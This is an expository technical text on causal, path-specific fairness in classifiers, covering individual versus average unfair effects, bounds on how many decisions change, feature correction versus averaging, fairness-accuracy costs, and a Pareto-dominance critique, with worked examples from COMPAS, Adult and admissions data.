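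Contrary to earlier studies, the estimated effect through oxygen readings on how often doctors used invasive ventilation was small. The effect on how long patients stayed on a ventilator was larger, but its size differed between the two collections. Because the readings include blood samples, the pathway also covers any racial difference in true oxygen levels that the other measurements do not explain, so it does not completely isolate the oximeter's error. The choice of patients also matters, because if misleading readings delayed some Black patients' admission to intensive care, the Black patients in the records might be sicker than they would otherwise have been.

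The outcome in this study is a clinical decision, not a prediction. A doctor may respond to a patient's breathing or appearance, which the records may not capture, and this could confound the relationship between the oxygen readings and the decision. If a hospital used a classifier to recommend ventilation from the recorded measurements alone, an auditor could replace the first term of the formula with the classifier, and that source of confounding would disappear. The auditor would still have to estimate what a Black patient's readings would have been if the patient had been white.

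## Does a zero average mean each person is treated fairly?

Most of the estimates in the previous section are averages over many people. An average unfair effect of zero can hide large effects on individuals if a classifier helps as many people as it harms.

Suppose an employer's classifier selects men who have worked in sales and women who have worked in accounts. Ten women apply, and only the direct path from sex to the prediction is unfair.

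| Applicants | Experience | Decision as a woman | Decision with sex changed to male | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 5 | Sales | Reject | Hire | +1 |
| 6 to 10 | Accounts | Hire | Reject | −1 |

The average effect is (5 − 5)/10 = 0, but all ten women would have received the opposite decision if the classifier had treated them as men.

### Three levels of effect

Let X be all of a person's recorded features, including the sensitive attribute. Let Ŷ_0 be the prediction the person would receive if the sensitive attribute were at its reference value, and Ŷ_π the prediction after the attribute changes along the unfair pathways only. The unfair effect can be measured at three levels.

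| Whom it describes | Quantity | Value in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone | Average of Ŷ_π − Ŷ_0 | 0 |
| People with identical features | Average of Ŷ_π − Ŷ_0 given X = x | +1 for sales, −1 for accounts |
| One person | Ŷ_π − Ŷ_0 | +1 or −1 |

Chikahara and colleagues say a classifier has "individual-level fairness" when its average effect is zero in every group of people with identical features. *Causal Conceptions of Fairness and their Consequences* (2022) has a looser condition that lets the analyst group people by fewer features. If the ten women all had the same years of experience and the analyst grouped them only by that, the average would again be zero.

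Effects with opposite signs also appear in real data. Rho and colleagues estimated how a woman's chance of a COMPAS risk score above 5 would change if she were a man, counting all pathways. For women with a misdemeanour charge and at most two prior charges, the chance would rise by 8 to 47 percentage points in the middle 95% of the sampled models. For women with a felony charge and more than two prior charges, it would fall by 2 to 41 points. The intervals for the other two combinations of charge type and number of prior charges include zero.

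The unfair effect can differ even between people with identical records. Suppose an employer scores applicants by subtracting their years of career break from their strength, and hires anyone who scores at least 2. Only the pathway through career breaks is unfair, and the reference value is female. Two men each have a strength of 4 and a one-year break, so both score 3 and are hired. With the breaks they would have had as women, one would still have been hired and the other would have been rejected.

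| | Break as a woman | Strength as a woman | Score as a woman | Score with the man's break | Effect on decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First man | 3 | 3 | 0 (reject) | 2 (hire) | +1 |
| Second man | 0 | 2 | 2 (hire) | 1 (reject) | −1 |

The effects for these two men cancel, so their average is zero. This cancellation cannot happen among women with identical records, provided the classifier always gives the same output for the same input. The women's recorded features are already the reference ones, so they all have the same Ŷ_0. If Ŷ_0 is a rejection, each woman's effect is either 0 or +1, so the average is zero only if every effect is zero.

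### Why the two predictions are rarely both known

An auditor who can run the classifier can find both predictions for a woman when the direct arrow is the only unfair pathway, but not when an unfair pathway runs through career breaks.

The auditor can estimate the average effect without knowing both predictions for the same person, because it is the share of people hired after the change minus the share hired at the reference value, and each share can be estimated separately. Suppose five out of ten people are hired in each case, so the average effect is zero. The same five may be hired both times, so that no decision changes, or the other five may be hired after the change, so that all ten decisions change. To tell these cases apart, the auditor needs the joint distribution of Ŷ_0 and Ŷ_π, which gives the frequency of each pair of decisions. Averaging the absolute values of the individual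 effects would stop them from cancelling, but it requires the same missing information.

Some methods fill the gap by assuming additive noise. Each feature V then has the form

V = f(direct causes of V) + U_V.

The earlier equation for career breaks, D = 2 − 2A + U_D, has this form, so the analyst could recover each applicant's noise and calculate what their break would have been as the other sex. Under this assumption, sex changes the career break by the same amount for everyone whose other direct causes are the same.

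The additive model may be false. If D = (2 − A)·U_D, a woman with a four-year break would have taken two years as a man, while a woman with a one-year break would have taken six months. Data can sometimes contradict the additive model, as in this case, where women's breaks would vary twice as much as men's. But equal variation would not confirm the model, because being a man might lengthen the break for some people and shorten it for others.

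*Toward Individual Fairness Without Centralized Data* (Wasif, Reddy and colleagues, 2026) fills the gap with generated records. The method is for institutions that train a classifier together without pooling their data, such as a bank, an employer and a credit bureau. Software generates a version of each person's record with a different sensitive attribute, and training penalises the classifier if its prediction changes. On three datasets, the share of decisions that changed was up to 98% lower than with other methods. But that share can be calculated only because the software picks one alternative record for each person, and there is no way to tell from the data whether it is the right one. Wasif and colleagues present their method as a way to enforce a declared policy, and do not claim to identify causal effects.

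### Bounds for people with the same features

Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *PC-Fairness*, calculate the range of effects that the data allow for any chosen group. Their measure is

P(Ŷ_π = 1 | o) − P(Ŷ_0 = 1 | o),

where o is whatever the analyst knows about the group. If o is empty, this is the average effect over everyone. If o contains all the recorded features, it is the average among people with identical records.

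To find the range, Wu and colleagues replace each variable's noise with a list of possible responses. For example, a yes-or-no variable with one yes-or-no cause can respond in four ways: always yes, always no, the same as its cause, or the opposite. A computer then searches for the largest and smallest effects that any mix of responses can produce while still reproducing the data. Because the search covers every model that fits the data and the graph, including models with hidden confounders, narrowing the range would require further assumptions. The lists grow quickly with the number of causes, and a yes-or-no variable with three yes-or-no causes has 256 possible responses.

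Wu and colleagues call a classifier fair to a group if the whole range lies within a chosen tolerance of zero, and unfair if the whole range lies beyond that tolerance on one side of zero. Otherwise, the data are not enough to tell whether it is fair. In their experiments, they used a tolerance of 10 percentage points.

In simulated data with a hidden confounder, the ranges calculated for the effect in four groups of people with identical features were all 100 points wide and included zero. In one group, the true effect was 15 points and the range ran from −45 to +55. An auditor who knew the group's prediction at the reference value but nothing about its prediction after the change would get a range just as wide.

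The ranges were much narrower in simulated data without hidden confounding. The average path-specific effect was between 17.7 and 18.4 points, which is clearly unfair, whereas an earlier method gave a range of −26 to +27.

Wu and colleagues also divided the Adult census data into eight groups by age, education and marital status, and measured the effect along all pathways in each. The effect was clearly beyond the tolerance in four groups and within it in one. For the other three, the data were not enough to tell whether the effect was within the tolerance. Each result is a group average, so even an exact value would not show how the effect varied within the group.

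### The probability of individual unfairness

Chikahara and colleagues measure the share of people whose decision would change, whatever the direction. They call

P(Ŷ_0 ≠ Ŷ_π)

the probability of individual unfairness. If it is zero, nobody's decision depends on the attribute through the unfair pathways. In the example with ten women, it is 1.

This probability depends on the joint distribution, so Chikahara and colleagues derive an upper bound from the two separate hiring rates. Let α be the share of people hired at the reference value and β the share hired after the change. If the two decisions were statistically independent, they would differ with probability α(1 − β) + β(1 − α). Chikahara and colleagues prove that the true probability is at most twice this:

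P(Ŷ_0 ≠ Ŷ_π) ≤ 2[α(1 − β) + β(1 − α)].

The proof starts from the largest possible number of changed decisions. The share of people hired only at the reference value cannot exceed α or 1 − β, and the share hired only after the change cannot exceed β or 1 − α. By symmetry, it is enough to consider cases where α ≤ β ≤ 1 − α. The two shares then add up to at most α + β. The proposed bound is larger than this by

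α + β − 4αβ = (α + β)(1 − α − β) + (α − β)².

Neither term on the right can be negative, because α + β is at most 1 in these cases. The table gives the bound for two pairs of hiring rates.

| | α = β = 0.5 | α = β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Average unfair effect | 0 | 0 |
| Share of decisions changed if independent | 0.5 | 0.18 |
| Chikahara and colleagues' bound | 1 | 0.36 |
| Largest possible share changed | 1 | 0.2 |
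| Smallest possible share changed | 0 | 0 |

If both hiring rates are 50%, the average effect is zero, but anywhere from none to all of the decisions could change. If both are 10%, at most 20% of decisions could change, which happens when the two sets of people hired do not overlap. The bound of 36% is therefore looser than necessary, but it varies smoothly with α and β, which suits the gradual adjustments used to train classifiers.

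Chikahara and colleagues add a penalty proportional to this bound during training, and they estimate α and β with the weighted averages described earlier. A strong enough penalty rules out hiring rates of 50% and 50%, which a limit on the average effect would always allow.

### How the method performed

Chikahara and colleagues compared their method with four others. Nabi and Shpitser's method limits the average effect, and Chiappa and Gillam's method corrects the features, assuming additive noise. The third leaves out every feature on an unfair pathway, and the fourth has no fairness constraint.

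They used three datasets:

- **Synthetic:** simulated applicants for a physically demanding job, with 5,000 for training and 1,000 for testing. The direct arrow and the pathway through number of children were unfair.
- **German Credit:** 900 loan applicants for training and 100 for testing.
- **Adult:** 34,001 people for training and 10,870 for testing.

The table gives the percentage of correct predictions on the test data. The German and Adult results are for neural networks, and the synthetic results are for logistic regression, a simpler model that Chikahara and colleagues did not combine with Chiappa and Gillam's method.

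| Method | Synthetic | German | Adult |
|---|---|---|---|
| No fairness constraint | 87.8 | 81.0 | 83.2 |
| Limit on the average effect | 83.4 | 78.0 | 81.2 |
| Chikahara and colleagues' method | 78.2 | 75.0 | 75.2 |
| Corrected features | – | 76.0 | 73.4 |
| Features left out | 76.1 | 73.0 | 74.7 |

They also compared four fairness statistics: the average effect, the spread of the average effects across groups with identical features, the bound, and the probability of individual unfairness. On the synthetic data, all four were close to zero for their method. Limiting the average effect brought only that statistic close to zero. The method with corrected features left a large spread between groups. The average effect and the bound are not defined for that method.

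On the German and Adult data, Chikahara and colleagues could calculate only the average effect and the bound, because the other two statistics require the true structural equations. Both were close to zero for their method. The classifier trained by limiting the average effect still had a high bound, so they could not tell from the data whether it was fair to individuals.

In another test on synthetic data, their method left 5.0% of decisions dependent on sex through the unfair pathways. Training with the true probability instead of the bound reduced this to 2.6%, with similar accuracy. When they generated data that satisfied the additive-noise assumption, their method and Chiappa and Gillam's method both reached 72.5% accuracy and changed few decisions.

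The main synthetic data break the additive-noise assumption in a fairly mild way. The noise is multiplied by the applicant's qualifications, but being a man still adds exactly one child and three points of strength for every applicant. The experiment therefore does not test how the methods perform when sex affects some people's features more than others'.

### When nearly everyone gets the same decision

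The bound is zero only if α and β are both 0 or both 1. In the first case, the employer would reject everyone, both at the reference value and after the change along the unfair pathways. In the second, it would hire everyone both times. A bound close to zero requires α and β to be both near 0 or both near 1. For example, if the average effect is zero and the bound is 10%, the employer hires either at most 2.6% or at least 97.4% of people at the reference value.

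This rules out many fair classifiers. Suppose an employer hires the better-qualified half of applicants and uses no other information, and sex does not affect qualifications. Nobody's decision depends on their sex, but α and β are both 0.5, so the bound is 1. The classifier that reversed the decisions for all ten women has the same bound. The largest possible share of changed decisions is also 1 when the auditor knows only the two hiring rates, so a tighter formula would not help.

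Chikahara and colleagues acknowledge that their condition may be too strict, but describe the loss of accuracy as slight. Their method was 75% accurate on the German data. A classifier that ignores all the features and always predicts the more common label would be right about 70% of the time, because 70% of the applicants are good risks. The test included only 100 people, so the five-point gap could easily be due to chance.

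In the Adult data, 76% of people earn $50,000 or less, or 75% if incomplete records are excluded. Always predicting the lower income would be about as accurate as the method, which scored 75.2%. The unconstrained classifier scored 83.2%, so the method lost almost all the accuracy that the features had added. The most likely explanation is that it gave everyone the same prediction, because a bound close to zero requires nearly identical predictions at the reference value, although the equal accuracy alone does not prove this.

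On the synthetic data, by contrast, Chikahara and colleagues' method was right 78% of the time. A classifier that gave everyone the same decision would be right only about half the time, because the equations imply that roughly half of the applicants are hired.

This is possible because the bound does not directly limit the decisions men actually receive. With female as the reference value, both α and β use the strength each person would have as a woman. An employer that hired only people stronger than any woman in the data would reject every woman and choose among the men by strength, but its bound would be zero.

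Something similar can happen in the synthetic data. More than a third of the applicants have qualification scores near zero, and among them no man and woman with the same score have the same strength. The classifier can hire men in this group for their strength without raising the bound much. Someone who accepts the pathway through strength may not object, but a bound of zero does not mean that women have a realistic chance of being hired.

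### Counting the people made worse off

The probability of individual unfairness treats gains and losses alike. Yan, Frauen and colleagues (2026), in *Path-specific harm decomposition*, count only the people whom an intervention makes worse off, and do so separately for each type of pathway. If A changes from 0 to 1 and M is the mediator, the shares harmed are

direct harm = P(Y(1, M(0)) < Y(0, M(0)))

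indirect harm = P(Y(1, M(1)) < Y(1, M(0))).

Total harm compares the starting point, Y(0, M(0)), with the end point, Y(1, M(1)). The direct and indirect harms need not add up to the total. In Yan and colleagues' example, the direct change moves half of the population from a good outcome to a bad one, and the indirect change moves them back. The other half move from bad to good and then back to bad. The direct change therefore harms the first half and the indirect change harms the second, even though nobody is worse off at the end.

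The average can also be favourable even when many people are harmed. In one simulation, the average direct effect was positive, but the direct pathway made 41% of people worse off.

These shares also depend on joint distributions, so Yan and colleagues derive bounds on them. They applied the bounds to Moving to Opportunity, an American experiment that offered poor families vouchers to move to less poor neighbourhoods. Earlier studies had found that the programme improved adults' mental health on average. Yan and colleagues estimate that the vouchers worsened the mental health of at least 27% of adults through channels other than neighbourhood poverty. For harm through neighbourhood poverty, the range was 0 to 97%, which is too wide to tell us much. The 27% lower limit holds only if there is no unmeasured confounding, and it counts any worsening, however slight.

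This work does not settle whether a classifier is fair to each person. Yan and colleagues study interventions such as vouchers and medicines, not sensitive attributes, and do not claim to have found the one correct definition of harm. They also face the same obstacle as Chikahara and colleagues, which is that averages alone do not determine how many people are harmed. If an auditor knows only that an employer would hire half of the applicants both before and after the change, the share who lose a job could be anything from zero to 50%.

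However, Yan and colleagues calculate bounds separately for people with the same background characteristics, then average them. Doing the same with Chikahara and colleagues' bound could make it less restrictive. For the employer that hires the better-qualified half, α and β are both 1 among the well qualified and both 0 among the rest. The bound is then zero in each group, so the classifier would incur no penalty.

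The uncertainty returns when equally qualified applicants get different decisions. If the employer hires half of them based on career breaks and strength, and would still hire half after the change, sex could affect anywhere from none to all of those decisions through the unfair pathway.

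## What does removing the unfair effect cost?

A developer who finds an unfair effect can try to build a classifier without it. The new classifier will usually predict the recorded labels less accurately, because the unfair pathways carry information about those labels. The loss in accuracy depends on the method and the size of the effect. Nabi and Shpitser limit the effect while fitting the model, whereas Chiappa and Gillam correct people's features before the classifier uses them.

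### Limiting the effect during fitting

Developers often fit a model by maximum likelihood, which means choosing the parameters that make the training data most probable. Nabi and Shpitser add limits on the unfair effect:

maximise L(α), subject to ε_l ≤ unfair effect ≤ ε_u,

where α stands for the parameters, L(α) is the probability of the training data under them, and ε_l and ε_u are the limits. In their experiments on real data, they measure the effect as an odds ratio, where 1 means no effect, and keep it between 0.95 and 1.05.

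The fitted model describes a "fair world" that resembles the real one as closely as the limits on the unfair effect allow. But new applicants come from the real world, and their features reflect the unfair influence. A woman's recorded career break, for example, may be longer than it would have been in the fair world. Nabi and Shpitser see no unique way to determine what her record would have been there, so they average the prediction over the possible values. The classifier then uses only the features that the constraint does not affect, such as age. Nabi and Shpitser accept that this ignores known facts about the applicant, but consider it unavoidable.

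### Correcting the features

Chiappa and Gillam disagree that it is unavoidable. They replace each affected feature with the value it would have had if the attribute had kept its reference value along the unfair pathways. Their linear model, introduced earlier, shows the difference. In a version with invented numbers, a lender predicts a credit rating Y from years of continuous employment M and savings L. The attribute A is 1 for women and 0 for men, with 0 as the reference value.

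M = 6 − 2A + U_M

L = 1 − A + M + U_L

Y = 10 − 3A + 2M + L + U_Y

The full model also contains a confounder such as age, which is the same for everyone here. The direct arrow and every pathway through employment are unfair, but the lender may use the influence of sex on savings that bypasses employment. The unfair effect is

b_AY + b_AM(b_MY + b_ML·b_LY) = −3 − 2(2 + 1·1) = −9.

A woman with seven years of employment and savings of 9 has noise terms U_M = 7 − 4 = 3 and U_L = 9 − 7 = 2. Without the unfair influence, her employment would be 6 + 3 = 9 years and her savings 1 − 1 + 9 + 2 = 11. Her predicted rating rises from 30 to 10 + 18 + 11 = 39.

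For the averaging method, suppose the constrained fit sets the two unfair coefficients, b_AY and b_AM, to zero and leaves the others unchanged. Other solutions are possible, but this one makes the methods easy to compare.

| | M | L | Ordinary prediction | Corrected features | Averaged features |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First woman | 7 | 9 | 30 | 39 | 28 |
| Second woman | 4 | 4 | 19 | 28 | 28 |
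| Man | 9 | 12 | 40 | 40 | 29 |

Both methods remove the 9-point penalty from women's average rating. But averaging gives every woman 28 and every man 29, whatever their employment and savings, which leaves the first woman with a lower rating than she had with the penalty. Correction keeps her 11-point lead over the second woman. She is then one point behind a man with the same noise terms, and that point comes from the pathway the lender is allowed to use.

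In this linear model, correction amounts to adding 9 points to every woman's ordinary prediction, so the classifier needs each applicant's sex as an input. Its formula becomes 10 + 6A + 2M + L, where the direct effect of +6 cancels the −6 that reaches the prediction through employment.

Correction relies on the equations for M and L. If they are wrong, some of the influence of sex ends up in the estimated noise, and the "corrected" features still contain it. Chiappa and Gillam therefore replace the noise with hidden variables that a neural network infers, and add a penalty during training if these variables are distributed differently for men and women. A strong penalty can also erase differences between individuals.

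### What the early experiments found

The first results date from 2018 and 2019. Nabi and Shpitser predicted reoffending in the COMPAS data and treated only the direct effect of race as unfair. Without a constraint on this effect, its odds ratio was 1.3 and the model's accuracy was 67.8%. Limiting the effect reduced accuracy to 66.4%, while removing race from the model instead reduced it to 64.0%.

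Accuracy fell much more on the Adult data, where the unfair pathways were the direct arrow and those through marital status. It dropped from 82% to 72%, below the roughly 76% from always predicting the lower income.

Chiappa, the sole author of the 2019 version of Chiappa and Gillam's paper, attributes this loss to the averaging. Without a constraint, the effect was an odds ratio of 3.64. Chiappa ran Nabi and Shpitser's method first with an upper limit of 3.7, which the model already met, and then with a limit of 1.05.

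| Method on the Adult data | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| All features, no constraint | 82.7% |
| Averaged features, limit of 3.7 | 73.8% |
| Averaged features, limit of 1.05 | 73.4% |
| Corrected features, no penalty | 81.2% |
| Corrected features, medium penalty | about 78% |
| Corrected features, strongest penalty | 73.4% |

Averaging alone lowered accuracy by about nine points, and the strict limit lowered it by less than half a point more. Correction gave higher accuracy until the penalty became very strong. Chiappa treats 78% as the fair accuracy because the hidden variables for men and women looked similar in histograms at that setting, but the true figure could be higher or lower. On the German Credit data, accuracy stayed at 76.0% at every penalty strength, though the test covered only 300 people.

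Chiappa and Gillam also altered the Berkeley admissions data to favour men, so that they knew exactly what the classifier should ignore. Predicting from sex and department was 71.6% accurate, while predicting from department alone was 67.9% accurate. Their method was 67.1% accurate, 4.5 points lower than using both. Of that loss, 3.7 points came from ignoring the discrimination they had added, and 0.8 points came from the method's imperfections.

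### The smallest possible loss

Nabi and Benkeser (2024), in *Fair Risk Minimization under Causal Path-Specific Effect Constraints*, derived a formula for the most accurate prediction that has no average unfair effect. Let f(z) be the best unconstrained prediction for people with features z, and Δ its unfair effect. Let G(z) measure how strongly a change in the prediction for those people would change Δ, and let V be the average of G(z)² over everyone. If squared error measures the loss, the best fair prediction is

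f*(z) = f(z) − Δ·G(z)/V,

and it increases the average squared error by Δ²/V. The formula makes the largest changes where they do most to reduce the unfair effect.

In the example of the employer who looks at degrees, suppose that half of the applicants are women and only the direct effect is unfair. With male as the reference value, Δ is −24 percentage points. For men, G is −1 divided by the share of applicants who are men, or −2. For women, G is 1 divided by the share of applicants who are women, multiplied by the ratio of the share of men with the same degree status to the share of women with it. For women with degrees, G is 2 × 0.6/0.5 = 2.4. V is then 4.08.

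| Applicants | Best prediction | G | Best fair prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women with a degree | 40% | 2.4 | 54% |
| Women without a degree | 20% | 1.6 | 29% |
| Men with a degree | 80% | −2 | 68% |
| Men without a degree | 20% | −2 | 8% |

If women had the same share of degrees as men, their predictions would now average 44%, the same as men's, so the direct effect is zero. The average squared error rises by only 0.014, from 0.18. But the employer had treated men and women without degrees identically, and the fair prediction puts men without degrees 21 points behind women without degrees. This offsets the 14 points by which women with degrees still trail men with degrees.

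If the developer instead predicts 62% for everyone with a degree and 20% for everyone without one, the direct effect is removed for each person. The error rises by 0.022, which is 0.008 more than with the previous approach. The way of limiting the average effect that adds the least error can therefore treat individuals poorly.

Nabi and Benkeser note that removing the unfair effect can change some people's predictions much more than others'. In one of their examples, one group's predicted outcomes are 0.75 higher than another's at every value of a background feature x, and the two groups tend to have different values of x. Predicting for everyone as though they belonged to the lower group would add about 0.28 to the average squared error, while the optimal solution adds about 0.10. The optimal solution changes most predictions slightly but a few by more than 1. These large changes mainly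 affect people whose value of x is rare in their group. Nabi and Benkeser suggest checking whose predictions change most and considering separate limits for people with different features.

The formula can produce scores below 0 or above 1. If the developer measures loss by cross-entropy, which heavily penalises confident mistakes, the scores always stay between 0 and 1, but the developer has to find the size of the adjustment by numerical search.

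In practice, the developer has to estimate f, Δ and G from data. Nabi and Benkeser simulated this estimation 1,000 times for each of several sample sizes. With correct statistical models, the error approached the minimum and the unfair effect approached zero as the samples grew. With a wrong model for the outcome, none of their four estimators reached the minimum error. Two still brought the unfair effect to zero in large samples because they estimated the effect in the model's own predictions. The other two did not, because they estimated the effect in the recorded outcomes, which differed from the effect in the predictions when the outcome model was wrong.

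### The cost of each pathway

Plečko and Bareinboim (2024), in *Fairness-Accuracy Trade-Offs*, divide the increase in a predictor's error among the causal pathways. The path-specific excess loss is the increase from removing the effect along one more pathway. The effects along the remaining pathways must stay equal to the corresponding effects on the label, as in their stricter rule described earlier.

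Suppose that salary is Y = 2A + 2W + U_Y and experience is W = A + U_W, where A is 1 for men, half of the employees are men, and U_W has a variance of 1. Among linear predictors, removing the effects of sex has these costs:

| Effect removed | Increase in squared error |
|---|---|
| Direct | 1 |
| Through experience | 5 |
| Both | 8 |

Removing the direct effect lowers accuracy by 1 unit if the developer does it first, and by 8 − 5 = 3 units if the developer has already removed the effect through experience. Plečko and Bareinboim average over every order, which again gives the Shapley value. The average loss is 2 units for the direct effect and 6 for the effect through experience. Each pathway contributes 2 to the salary gap between men and women, so removing the direct effect closes more of the gap for each unit of lost accuracy.

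Half of the total cost of 8 comes from ignoring differences in experience among people of the same sex. Chiappa and Gillam's correction would keep those differences and cost only 4. It would give sex a direct effect of −2 to cancel the +2 effect through experience. Plečko and Bareinboim do not allow this because they require each effect to be zero separately. The cost therefore depends on whether the effect along each unfair pathway must be zero or only their sum.

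For COMPAS, accuracy is measured by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen person who reoffended has a higher score than a randomly chosen person who did not. Random guessing gives 50%. Removing the effect of race through offence records and the degree of the charge lowered AUROC by about 12% and the racial gap in scores by 5 percentage points. Removing the part of the gap due to confounding by age and sex lowered AUROC by 6% and the gap by 3 points. Removing the direct effect barely changed AUROC. In data on credit card defaults, removing the effect of sex through mediators such as education and financial history lowered AUROC by 5% and the gap between the sexes by 1.5 points. The other two components were too small to detect.

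These figures can support a defence of business necessity. Plečko and Bareinboim mention that the European Court of Justice has accepted a loss of accuracy as part of such a defence in some rulings.

Removing an unfair effect has to reduce accuracy if the labels contain that effect, because a perfect predictor would reproduce it. Other researchers have found little or no trade-off between fairness and accuracy, but Plečko and Bareinboim point out that those studies often require equal error rates, which a perfect predictor always satisfies.

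### Policies that every stakeholder would reject

Nilforoshan, Gaebler and colleagues, in *Causal Conceptions of Fairness and their Consequences*, measure the cost in outcomes instead of accuracy. They imagine a college with a limited number of places. Each stakeholder gives a value u(x) to admitting an applicant with recorded features x:

u(x) = probability of graduating if admitted + λ if the applicant belongs to an underrepresented racial group.

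The weight λ can be zero or any positive number, so stakeholders may disagree about how much diversity matters. The theorem covers any set of stakeholders who agree on which applicants are worth admitting at all and rank applicants within each racial group in the same order.

A policy meets their path-specific condition if

E[Ŷ_π | W] = E[Ŷ | W],

where Ŷ is the admission decision, Ŷ_π is the decision after race changes from its actual value along the unfair pathways, and W is a category based on the applicant's features. The two averages must be exactly equal in every category. The theorem states that for almost every possible population, any policy that meets this condition is strongly Pareto dominated. In other words, the college could adopt another policy, with no more places, that all of these stakeholders would prefer.

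The proof starts from the undominated policies, which admit everyone above some threshold of u(x) within each racial group. The college therefore chooses only one threshold per group. The limit on places and the fairness condition in one category leave at most one such policy, which would satisfy the condition in another category only by coincidence. As stated, the theorem therefore needs W to have at least two categories, and it does not cover a limit on a single average over everyone, such as Nabi and Shpitser's.

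The result is most extreme when W contains all the recorded features. Suppose the college sees only race and a test score, and that both the direct use of race and its influence through the score are unfair. Suppose also that the highest chance of admission the policy gives anyone is 90%. If the applicants with that chance had been of the other race, they would have had a range of scores, and their average chance must still be 90%. Nobody has a higher chance, so every applicant of the other race must have a 90% chance, whatever their score. The same argument in reverse shows that everyone in the first group must also have a 90% chance, so the college has to run a lottery. If it also records age, and race does not affect age, it may select by age but not by score.

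A small example shows why the stakeholders would object. A college has 50 places and 100 applicants, half of them from an underrepresented group. High scorers have a 90% chance of graduating and low scorers 30%. The underrepresented group has 20 high scorers and the other group has 30. On average, a lottery admits 25 people from each group, and 30 of the 50 graduate. If the college instead admits 26 people from the underrepresented group, including all 20 high scorers, and 24 high scorers from the other group, about 41 graduate. This class is more diverse and has more graduates, so every stakeholder prefers it to the lottery's, whatever their λ.

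In a simulation with 100,000 applicants, Nilforoshan and colleagues found that for each causal definition of fairness they tested, another policy would have produced both more graduates and a more diverse class.

### Replies

The lottery result depends on race affecting people's scores by different amounts. If race lowered every affected score by 10 points, the college could meet the condition by using two thresholds 10 points apart. Chiappa and Gillam's linear model also has constant effects, so neither the lottery result nor the general theorem applies to it. The theorem assumes that an applicant's value under one race does not determine their value under the other. Nilforoshan and colleagues regard constant effects as exceptional, which seems right for test scores.

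The labels used to measure accuracy may also be biased. On the altered Berkeley data, the most accurate classifier best reproduced the discrimination Chiappa and Gillam had added. Anyone who wants fair admissions has no reason to object to losing 3.7 points of accuracy by ignoring sex. Nabi and Shpitser argue on similar grounds that predictions should be made for the fair world, not the real one. But nobody has labels from the fair world, so a developer cannot check a classifier's accuracy there without trusting the causal model. With real data, it is also hard to tell how much of the lost accuracy comes from removing discrimination and how much from discarding useful information, as the averaging method did on Adult.

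This reply is weaker against the theorem, which does not require stakeholders to value the recorded label. If graduation is a biased measure of success, they can use a better one, and the theorem still applies.

The assumption about stakeholders is easier to challenge. The function u(x) assigns value only to who gets in, regardless of how the college decided. The theorem therefore excludes anyone who thinks it wrong to reject someone because of their race even if the resulting class is better. The court in *Carson* was also concerned with how the employer decided. Stakeholders may also disagree about rankings within a group. Some may favour applicants from poor schools over others in the same group with slightly better prospects of graduating.

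Nilforoshan and colleagues would drop the fairness constraint and have the college maximise an agreed measure of value that includes diversity. They acknowledge that the college would have to estimate the effects of its decisions and find out what people prefer. Such a policy could use race to adjust for a test that underrates one group on average. But an applicant whom the test underrated by more than the average would still be at a disadvantage, and the college would have no reason to correct this unless doing so improved the class as a whole.
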